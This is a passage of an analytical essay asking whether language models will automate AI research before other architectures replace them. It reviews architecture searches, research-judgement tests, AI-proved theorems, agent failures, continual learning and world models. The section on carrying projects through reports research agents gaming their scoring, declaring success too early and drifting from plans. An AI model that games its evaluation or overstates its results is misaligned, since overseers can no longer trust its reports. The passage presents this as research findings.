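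Liu and colleagues gave every design the same amount of computing power, which makes their comparison fairer than ASI-Arch's. They then trained the winner at a larger size:

| Test | GDN2, 150 million | New design, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
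| Finding a planted fact in a long text (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design was better overall at both sizes, but the gains came on different tasks. The small model gained four points at finding facts and lost a little on common sense, while the larger one gained almost two points on common sense and hardly anything at finding facts. If a ninefold increase in size can change where the gains appear this much, small experiments are a poor guide to how a design will perform at the frontier. The largest training runs probably use at least 500,000 times as much computation as training one of these 1.3-billion-weight models.

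People also made the most important choices in both projects. They decided to work on linear attention, picked the design to improve and defined what counted as better. The agents in Liu and colleagues' study could change how the memory worked, but not the number of layers or the rest of the network. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar loop to training data and training algorithms as well. Agents are therefore starting to work on more of the model, but people still set the goal of each search.

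### A company built around the idea

Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. The company wants to be "the most automated AI lab in the world" and to start by automating its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It is working on architectures that scale better than transformers and on learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Tworek was seeking $500 million to $1 billion and wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience.

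In an interview that 许 summarises for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, Tworek says he thinks the transformer is now the bottleneck in AI progress and has lasted mainly because alternatives were so hard to try. Researchers had to write difficult code for each new design, then persuade their company to give them the chips and colleagues for a larger test. Cheap coding agents remove much of the coding difficulty, and he hopes to cut the time for an experiment from a month to a day.

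He also said that agents execute clear instructions very well but are not yet good at open-ended exploration, so people at his company still supply the ideas. He guessed that human researchers would remain important for at least another two years, after which AI would run the whole cycle from hypothesis to result.

Tworek has an obvious reason to say that the big companies are stuck, since he is raising money to compete with them. But his point about code is plausible, and it applies to everyone. His argument is weaker on the second obstacle, because agents don't make large training runs much cheaper. A billion dollars would pay for many small experiments but only a few large ones, while the biggest companies can afford many of both.

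### Which comes first, and by how long?

If language models help design their own replacement, whether the continuity claim is true depends on when people stop being necessary. Suppose scaffolded transformers can run a laboratory alone by early 2028, and then design a network without attention that replaces them in 2029. The strict claim is true, because the first system to automate the research was a scaffolded transformer, even though its successor was not.

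But if people at Core Automation or elsewhere used the same agents to find the new design in 2027, and a model with that design was the first that could do AI research without people, the strict claim would be false for full automation, even though transformers had written nearly all the code.

Transformers currently look more likely to automate AI research than to be replaced first. The searches above have produced only better versions of known layers. A radically different design would have to appear soon, work at large scale and then overtake models that are improving quickly. Hybrids could easily spread in that time, but the claim would still hold.

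The gap between the first system to automate AI research and a successor with a different architecture might be short. Past changes of architecture give some idea of how long the switch takes when people do the work. Transformers displaced recurrent networks in about three years, and linear attention took almost five to reach a very large model. The last stage, scaling up, can go much faster. Moonshot released Kimi Linear, with 48 billion weights, in October 2025, and about nine months later had Kimi K3, which is essentially a scaled-up version with 2.8 trillion.

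Suppose that a new design would take people 24 months to bring to the frontier, of which 18 go on ideas, code and small experiments and six on large training runs. If automation makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the total is

18/10 + 6 = 7.8 months

At Tworek's thirtyfold speed-up, it would still take 6.6 months, because nearly all the remaining time goes on training runs. AI Central (2026) similarly describes ASI-Arch's feedback loop as still slow. A gap of six months to a year is therefore a reasonable guess if a much better design exists and the company wants to build it. The gap could be only weeks if people and agents had started the large training runs before the first system crossed the threshold. It could last for years if chips are scarce, companies hold back, or the agents keep finding that an improved transformer works best.

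A short gap would leave people little time to check whether their safety methods work on the new design, and the first system might be doing much of the checking. The goal of its search would also matter. When Liu and colleagues told their agents to improve only text prediction, they found a different design, which did much better on one prediction test but worse at recall and common sense. None of these searches rewarded a design for being easy for people to monitor. A company could add that to the goal, but it would have to do so before the agents began.

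## Do language models lack an ability that research needs?

In the searches for new architectures, people chose the problem and defined what counted as better. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. Perhaps companies haven't trained models for this work yet, or don't trust them with it. Some critics suspect that language models lack an ability that more training of the same kind won't supply. If so, people will still do part of AI research until somebody invents a different kind of system, and the continuity claim will fail at the higher thresholds.

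Critics have proposed four such gaps: judgement about what to try, originality, carrying a long project through, and learning from experience.

### Judgement about what to try next

Research judgement matters more as coding gets easier. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. The company considers it unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce good research judgement. In one future it describes, AI progress stalls for lack of that judgement, and resuming it takes a new idea, such as an architecture that replaces the transformer. Anthropic, which sells language models, doesn't think this future is likely, but its description matches the critics' argument.

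Anthropic has also published a direct test, based on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher began a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

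Because the researcher had gone wrong in every one of these cases, almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose researchers are about to go wrong in a share *q* of all moments. Mythos Preview's overall rate of winning would be

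0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

which exceeds one half only if *q* is above 68%. Anthropic's researchers presumably don't go wrong two thirds of the time, so they still choose better than the model on average.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge might also favour proposals from its own family of models, but it favoured people in most of the second set of cases, so any such bias can't be overwhelming.

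Choosing a whole project is harder to test, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. The closest test was a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford. They had more than 100 language-technology researchers write research ideas or review them without knowing which came from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. But of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

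In a follow-up study in 2025, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers scored the finished work. Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared. An idea can evidently look good in a proposal because nobody has yet tried it and found out why it won't work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but they are a good reason to distrust any test that evaluates only proposals.

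Anthropic replies to the critics that models may eventually learn research taste, as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles after initially being bad at both. The 13-point rise fits this view, at least for decisions whose results arrive within a session.

### Originality, and a year of proofs

A year ago, many experts doubted that language models could have an important idea of their own. In November 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers thought they were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem (cited in Trehan and Chopra, 2026, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*). Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, wrote in September 2025 that AI could help him get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025).

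In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this proof for as long as he had known her. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve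 been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

These results rule out the simplest form of the objection, that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. A single case makes it easier to judge whether the results involve new ideas or a very skilful use of old ones, and the best documented case is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know when quantum computers can have a large advantage. They considered algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, and counted how many bits each algorithm looks at. The chance that a quantum algorithm answers yes after *T* looks is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2*T*, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. They conjectured that every such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one influential bit, meaning one whose flipping changes the value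 noticeably on average. If so, an ordinary computer could repeatedly look at the most influential bit and fix its value in the polynomial, until the polynomial was nearly constant. Quantum computers would therefore have no enormous advantage on most random inputs for questions of this kind.

Earlier bounds on the influence shrank exponentially as the degree *d* grew. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives one that shrinks much more slowly:

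largest influence ≥ *c* × (variance)^(5/2) / *d*⁶

where *c* is a fixed positive number. Doubling the degree lowers this bound by a factor of 64, whatever the degree. A bound proportional to 1/2^*d* would fall by a factor of about 1,000 when the degree went from 10 to 20, and by another million when it went from 20 to 40.

David Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built the research software. In that software, many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed ideas, tried to combine them and supervised one another. Before any step of the final proof existed, they had found some older inequalities from probability theory and set themselves the goal of extending them to fractional certificates. A certificate is a set of bits that settles the answer by itself. A fractional certificate assigns weights to the bits so that any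 change that flips the answer alters bits whose weights total at least 1. Its size is the sum of its weights.

The central step is an inequality for any yes-or-no function *f*:

largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/cost over inputs where *f* is yes) × (average of 1/cost over inputs where *f* is no)

Both averages run over all inputs and count the others as zero. If *f* reports the first bit, that bit alone is a certificate for every input. Each average is then ½, so the right-hand side is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. This is exactly right, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. In other words, when certificates are short, some bit must matter a lot. People had already shown that low-degree polynomials have short certificates. The rest of the proof turns the polynomial into yes-or-no questions about whether its value exceeds some threshold, then converts the answer back.

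The copies proposed this inequality before the proof's other main statements, but proved it only after finding two supporting results. They completed the proof on the third day. When asked to go further, they improved it twice, and Lean checked each version.

Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, trace each main step of the proof to ideas already in the literature. In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang connected the conjecture to fractional certificates and proposed a plan for proving it. But the main step of their plan was another conjecture, and Turturean's paper includes a counterexample to it. The new inequality serves the purpose they intended for their conjecture. As far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved even the simpler version for ordinary certificates.

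A rival attempt is further evidence that the missing idea was hard to find. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) disclose in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* that they had spent four months on the problem with ChatGPT 5.6 and 6. They had reached similar ideas but nothing that could take the place of this inequality. Four days after Turturean posted the proof, they used a special case of the inequality to complete a much shorter proof.

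So an AI system supplied the idea that specialists working with other AI systems had lacked. The model may not deserve all the credit, because Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much the research software contributed. He also thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. This makes the result more like excellent research than a leap people could not have made, but automating AI research doesn't require such leaps.

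### What proofs can't show about experiments

An agent searching for a proof needs judgement to choose which of many possible lemmas to pursue. But a wrong choice wastes little except computing time, and a proof checker such as Lean can determine with certainty whether the resulting proof is correct. AI laboratories have no equivalent tool. A new training method might beat the old one because it is better, because of a bug or because of luck, and the difference may vanish in a larger model. Each test to find out uses chips that another experiment needs. Matt Pines, who runs Physical Superintelligence, makes a similar distinction between mathematics and physics, where experiments must confirm what a computer works out, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

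People had also chosen the problems. Aaronson and Ambainis noticed that a question about quantum computers could depend on a question about polynomials, and it took years of human work to establish that the polynomial question was worth answering. A laboratory's staff spend much of their time deciding which questions are worth answering.

Published proofs also leave out the failed attempts. Aaronson assumed OpenAI had tried his conjecture and was surprised not to find it in the company's October release. An unpublished failure does a mathematician no harm, but a laboratory has to pay for every experiment that fails.

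The 2026 proofs have weakened the argument that models lack originality much more than the argument that they lack judgement. Models can find a missing idea when they can check their progress as they go, but they haven't shown that they can tell which idea is worth running on a large cluster for a month.

### Carrying a project through

Trehan and Chopra tested a more ordinary requirement, keeping a project on course from idea to paper. They built a deliberately simple scaffold of six agents that shared a folder of files, and gave it four machine learning ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the research and assessed the results, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code in Claude Code.

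Three of the attempts failed. The fourth tested a way to detect prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and produced a paper showing that the method doesn't work well. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted it, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. People still reviewed the ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down the paper's claims.

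Trehan and Chopra describe six ways in which the agents went wrong:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on habits from training | Installing an old version of a software library despite an instruction to search for the newest |
| Drifting from the plan | Replacing the planned method with a simpler one after a run hit its limits with 1% of the training done |
| Losing track | Inventing new settings instead of looking up the ones in the plan |
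| Declaring success too early | Describing the work as the first ever in its field |
| Missing craft knowledge | Testing an idea although the system it built on scored 95% below published results |
| Poor experimental design | Running an experiment with a single random starting point, so that luck could explain the result |

This account is careful but covers only a small number of cases. Each idea had only one full attempt, and Trehan and Chopra didn't measure how often each failure happened or which of their fixes helped. All three models date from 2025, when the longest time horizon Trehan and Chopra could cite was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's figure a year later was roughly ten times as long, on a harder set of tasks.

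Newer models seem to drift less. Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, even on open-ended tasks. Claude traced the crashes of training jobs to one obscure setting, whereas the 2025 agents had worked around problems instead of finding the cause. Anthropic's nine agents also kept their project on weak-to-strong training going for days.

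Those nine agents also tried to game their scoring, which is similar to declaring success too early. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that Anthropic itself considered the task unusually well suited to automation. A more capable agent may produce a false success that is harder to spot than a paper's claim to be the first on its subject. Trehan and Chopra advise checking the raw data, because their own assessing agent had relied on another agent's optimistic summaries.

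Most of these failures seem to come from training rather than the design. Trehan and Chopra suspect that models are too optimistic because developers reward them for being agreeable, and that models lack craft knowledge because published papers leave out failed attempts. Developers can change the rewards, and research agents now produce records of failed attempts every day, which models could train on. A cheap and useful test would be to give a model from late 2026 the same four ideas and the same simple scaffold.

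### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the argument that language models don't learn on the job in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent around 100 hours building tools that used language models to help produce his podcast. The models did a passable job but didn't improve with practice as a human assistant would. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil try once, sending the pupil away and giving written notes to the next one, and he argued that no notes would be good enough. He guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by about 2032.

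Companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel also argued that December that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills by themselves on the job.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the related argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and a person to one who practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. The second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thought that a system able to learn like a person was five to 20 years away and would need new research. His company exists to do such research, so he has a stake in the answer.

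Patel's complaint is that models don't retain what they learn, and Sutskever's is that they need too many examples to learn it. These problems call for different remedies, because a model could remember everything and still learn slowly.

Agents' time horizons are much shorter on OpenAI's own research tasks than on METR's tasks. This gives Sutskever some support, because it is what we would expect if models do best on tasks like those they trained on. But agents are improving quickly on OpenAI's tasks too, and a slow learner can still learn a lot with enough practice. The student who practices for 10,000 hours still wins the programming contests, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model through practice problems at once.

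### Remedies, and which ones would break the claim

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to let the model read more at once. Several models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about six days to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. This is plenty for a short project, but an agent working for several months has to discard most of its history.

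Written notes last longer. Trehan and Chopra had their agents keep a file of settings and a log of each session, which helped until the agents had so many files that managing them became a problem. Notes also can't easily hold skills that nobody knows how to put into words, as in Patel's saxophone example.

A company can also retrain the model. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5 by August 2026, with three versions in between. At that pace, a lesson from one project could in principle be trained into the weights in about two months.

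Updating the weights while the model works would be closer to how people learn. But training a network on new things can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Updating each copy separately would also be expensive, because the company would have to store and run a different set of weights for each one instead of serving thousands of users with the same set. Small add-on networks would reduce the cost, but would probably also reduce how much each copy could learn.

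Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues introduced in November 2025, treats a network as several learners that update at different speeds. An ordinary transformer has only the fastest and slowest kinds. Its attention adapts to each new token but keeps nothing once the text is gone, while its weights keep what they learned in training but don't change afterward. The team's test model, Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds in between. Each block updates its weights after a set number of tokens, so blocks with short intervals pick up details quickly and blocks with long intervals remember longer. The models in the original tests had at most about 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

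| Remedy | Where lessons are kept | Part of the strict claim that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | In the text the model reads | None |
| Written notes | In files outside the model | None |
| Frequent retraining | In the weights, after a project ends | None, unless updates arrive during a project |
| Updating weights in use | In the weights of each copy | Fixed weights |
| Nested Learning | In blocks that change at different speeds | Fixed weights, and also the transformer if the system works without attention |

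None of these would make the loose claim false, because every system in the table could still start from pretraining on text and run in a scaffold.

Public accounts of research agents in 2026, including AIDE² and Anthropic's nine agents, mention only context, notes and new model versions as ways to retain what the agents learn. Physical Superintelligence also builds memory systems for its agents. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a model's weights change during a project. A company could be privately updating weights this way, but Demis Hassabis still lists continual learning as a missing piece, and Jerry Tworek's startup is raising money to build it.

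Notes have been enough for projects that last days. The copies of Claude that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture built on one another's partial results, and they could safely rely on each result once it was proved. Experimental research produces vaguer lessons, such as which measurements to distrust. How well notes preserve these lessons over six months is still mostly unknown.

### The gap that newer models have not clearly narrowed

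Recent models are better than earlier ones at open-ended coding, choosing the next step in a session and proving theorems. Judging whole research proposals is the ability most likely not to have improved.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly and scored one proposal clearly higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Nearly all of the 19 models tested were close to the 50% that guessing would give, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were near the top on general tests of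 agents.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a slow improvement would not be detectable. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. They think future models could close the gap.

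Another problem with *TASTE*, raised by a reader on LessWrong, is that people seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little before choosing and couldn't search the web, so perhaps neither gave a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the proposals would have worked. In Si and colleagues' experiment, experts' ratings changed so much once people had done the work that it is hard to treat first impressions as the truth. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Still, a model with good judgement should agree with experienced researchers more often than chance, at least on the clear cases that Baig and colleagues selected.

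The two tests of judgement differ in how long it takes to find out who was right. In Anthropic's test the answer came later in the same session, but a proposal may take months to succeed or fail. Developers have few such results to train on, so Sutskever's complaint that models need too many examples matters most for judging proposals.

Learning during use is a different kind of gap, because a new model version with fixed weights may take better notes but still can't turn this week's experience into a lasting skill. Research could be automated without closing this gap if notes and retraining are good enough. But if judging research directions depends on months of experience in one laboratory, the first system to do research without people may need weights that change as it works. The strict claim would then fail, even if that system began as an ordinary language model.

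## Could world models or learning from experience get there first?

Some well-known researchers doubt that language models will ever learn well enough from experience, and several have left large AI companies to build alternatives. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants AI to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's game-playing programs, wants it to learn by trial and error without human text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who isn't building an alternative, expects somebody to find a brain-like learning method far more powerful than language models.

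If one of these approaches produced the first system to automate AI research, even the loose continuity claim would be false. LeCun's and Silver's approaches are probably too far behind to do that by 2028. Byrnes's scenario is harder to rule out, because the method he describes might overtake everything else with very little warning.

### LeCun's case against predicting text

A language model learns mostly from what people have written down, and LeCun thinks this leaves out most of what people know. He likes to compare a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the child's optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, the child has taken in

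16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A model trained on ten trillion tokens has read about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or a fiftieth as much.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. The difference also matters less for AI research than for most work. Learning to pour a drink takes experience that no book contains, but the papers, code and logs of AI research are already text.

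LeCun has also argued that mistakes build up as a model writes. If each token has a chance *e* of introducing an error the model can't recover from, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 in 1,000, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time.

This assumes that the model can't recover from mistakes, but reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, and agents can run tests. The 2026 proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the proof beyond repair, the chance of finishing it would have been about one in 36 million.

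LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. But he told Wired that they were becoming "really good at generating code", though they would not lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. AI research consists largely of coding, so language models could automate much of it even if he is right about human-level intelligence.

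His view conflicts with the continuity claim mainly over planning. Full automation requires a system to break a vague goal into steps and predict roughly where each will lead. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that supporters of world models think language models are unreliable on long tasks because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect.

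### Predicting what matters and ignoring the rest

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. Suppose a video shows a car on a road lined with trees. A model that predicts pixels has to predict how every leaf will move, which is impossible and mostly useless. A JEPA turns the video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts that instead of the pixels. If training goes well, the representation keeps the car's position and drops the motion of the leaves.

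If *x* is the part of the video that the model sees and *y* is a part hidden from it, training reduces

error = distance between *P*(*E*(*x*)) and *E*′(*y*)

Here *E* and *E*′ are networks that produce representations, and *P* is a network that predicts the second representation from the first. If *E* and *E*′ turned every video into the same numbers, the error would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. A common remedy is to make *E*′ a slowly updated average of recent versions of *E* instead of training it directly.

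To plan, the system needs a version of *P* that also takes an action as input. Suppose a robot has to move a cup and has a picture of the cup in the right place. The system generates many sequences of arm movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to that of the picture. The robot makes the first movement, observes the result and plans again.

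In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion weights, on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. Without further training, the model controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and it successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time.

Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, which supports LeCun's view that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. But people had to give the system pictures of the intermediate goals, such as the gripper holding the cup. It could work out how to reach each goal, but in research, choosing the intermediate goals is harder than reaching them.

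Other developers build world models that generate the images themselves. Transformer notes that Google DeepMind announced work on large models of this kind at the start of 2025. In July 2026, AMI Labs' Pascale Fung argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over these image-generating models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

### What could a world model add to AI research?

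AI research happens mostly on computers, so a useful world model for it would predict how changing the data, the network size or the learning method would affect a training run. Researchers with good taste make these predictions in their heads, which lets them avoid many experiments that would fail.

A JEPA might suit this job because a researcher rarely needs to know every number in a training log. Usually it is enough to know whether the run will become unstable or whether the method will still work in a larger model. Such predictions would help with judging whole research proposals, the skill at which language models have least clearly improved. This is probably the best argument that LeCun's approach could matter for automating AI research.

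But a model would need records of a great many experiments, including failed ones, to learn to make such predictions. The companies that develop language models have these records, and their agents add more every day. These companies could train a language model on the records too, so a new kind of system would have to learn much more from the same data to outperform it.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), wants to build systems that understand physics, keep lasting memories and plan complex actions, Fortune (2025) reported before its launch. It hopes to work with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics, and LeCun has given no date for its first world model, according to The News International. The company isn't aiming to automate AI research, so an early success would be more likely to change factories than AI laboratories.

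In March 2026, when it was less than three months old, AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would start with fundamental research and would not have a product within three months or revenue within six. He also predicted that "world models" would be the next buzzword, and that within six months every company would use the term to raise money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

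Investors have also put $1 billion into World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a similar move towards robots and the physical world, including by Louis Castricato, who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. Such companies may do very well without ever competing to automate AI research.

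### Learning without human text

Silver's target is broader and includes intellectual work. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, published a paper announcing an "era of experience". They expect experience to eventually provide far more data than people have written, and agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from it, as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* explains.

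Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained to think as people do inherits people's mistakes. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained the weather by the moods of spirits, and reading more text from that time wouldn't have corrected the mistake. The AI would have needed to make predictions, act and see what happened. Silver and Sutton want agents to do this over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results such as energy use or error rates, not only on people's opinions of their answers.

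AI research offers such rewards, but some come very late. Sutton's best-known contribution, temporal-difference learning, deals with this by letting an agent learn before it knows the final result. The agent keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After a step from situation *s* to situation *s*′, with immediate reward *r*, it updates the estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α* × [*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

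Here *α* sets how fast the agent learns, and *γ* sets how much it discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent thinks a project has a 50% chance of success. It runs a small test, gets a good result and now estimates 80%. With *α* = 0.1, *γ* = 1 and no immediate reward, its estimate for projects at the earlier stage rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53 before this project's outcome is known.

This could help an agent learn research judgement from fewer finished projects, but only if its estimates are reasonably good. If it misjudges what a promising small test implies, it will also misjudge the earlier decisions that led to the test. Developers could also train a language model this way, so the technique alone doesn't favour Silver's approach.

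Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the paper. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge, from simple motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. Both work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product, Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reported in April. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that its hires include veterans of Google DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep.

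Sutton has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure builds on an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. That algorithm was designed for a related problem, that networks trained for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new.

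Ineffable plans to teach its agent in a world built for the purpose, which seems to conflict with Sutton's doubts about simulators. Those doubts apply less to AI research, because an agent can run real experiments on computers.

### What AlphaZero did, and what came before it

Silver's main precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero did the same for Go alone. For each position, its network produces a list of move probabilities, *p*, and a prediction of who will win, *v*. A search through possible continuations then produces better probabilities, *π*, and the finished game shows the actual winner, *z*. Leaving out a minor term, training reduces

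(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

The first part teaches the network to predict the winner, and the second teaches it to choose the moves that the search preferred. A better network then improves the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Ineffable's budget would easily cover millions of small AI experiments. ASI-Arch, the system that searched for better forms of linear attention, used about $34 of computing per design. At that price, 4.9 million designs would cost about $170 million. However, most of ASI-Arch's designs were too small to be a good guide to frontier models.

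The larger obstacle is at the start of training, when an agent without pretraining would almost never write a working program and so would have little to learn from. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game because somebody wins even when both players choose moves at random. Ineffable would have to lead its agent from very simple tasks to programming and then to research. The agent might also learn inefficiently. Transformer notes that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while a person can learn to drive in about 50 hours.

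The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 first learned from human games. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used none, 19 months later. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the more complicated video game StarCraft, also started by imitating human players. If AI research followed the same pattern, a system trained on human work would automate it first, and a system that learned without human examples would then surpass it. In that case, Silver could be right about the best way to build superintelligence and the continuity claim could still be true.

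### Byrnes and the late arrival

Byrnes thinks the decisive discovery could come from somewhere much less visible than the work of LeCun and Silver, who have published results, hired well-known people and raised money publicly. In a June 2025 essay, Byrnes argued that the human brain proves a far better learning method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Yet the same design, unmodified, let people invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and language models don't have it.

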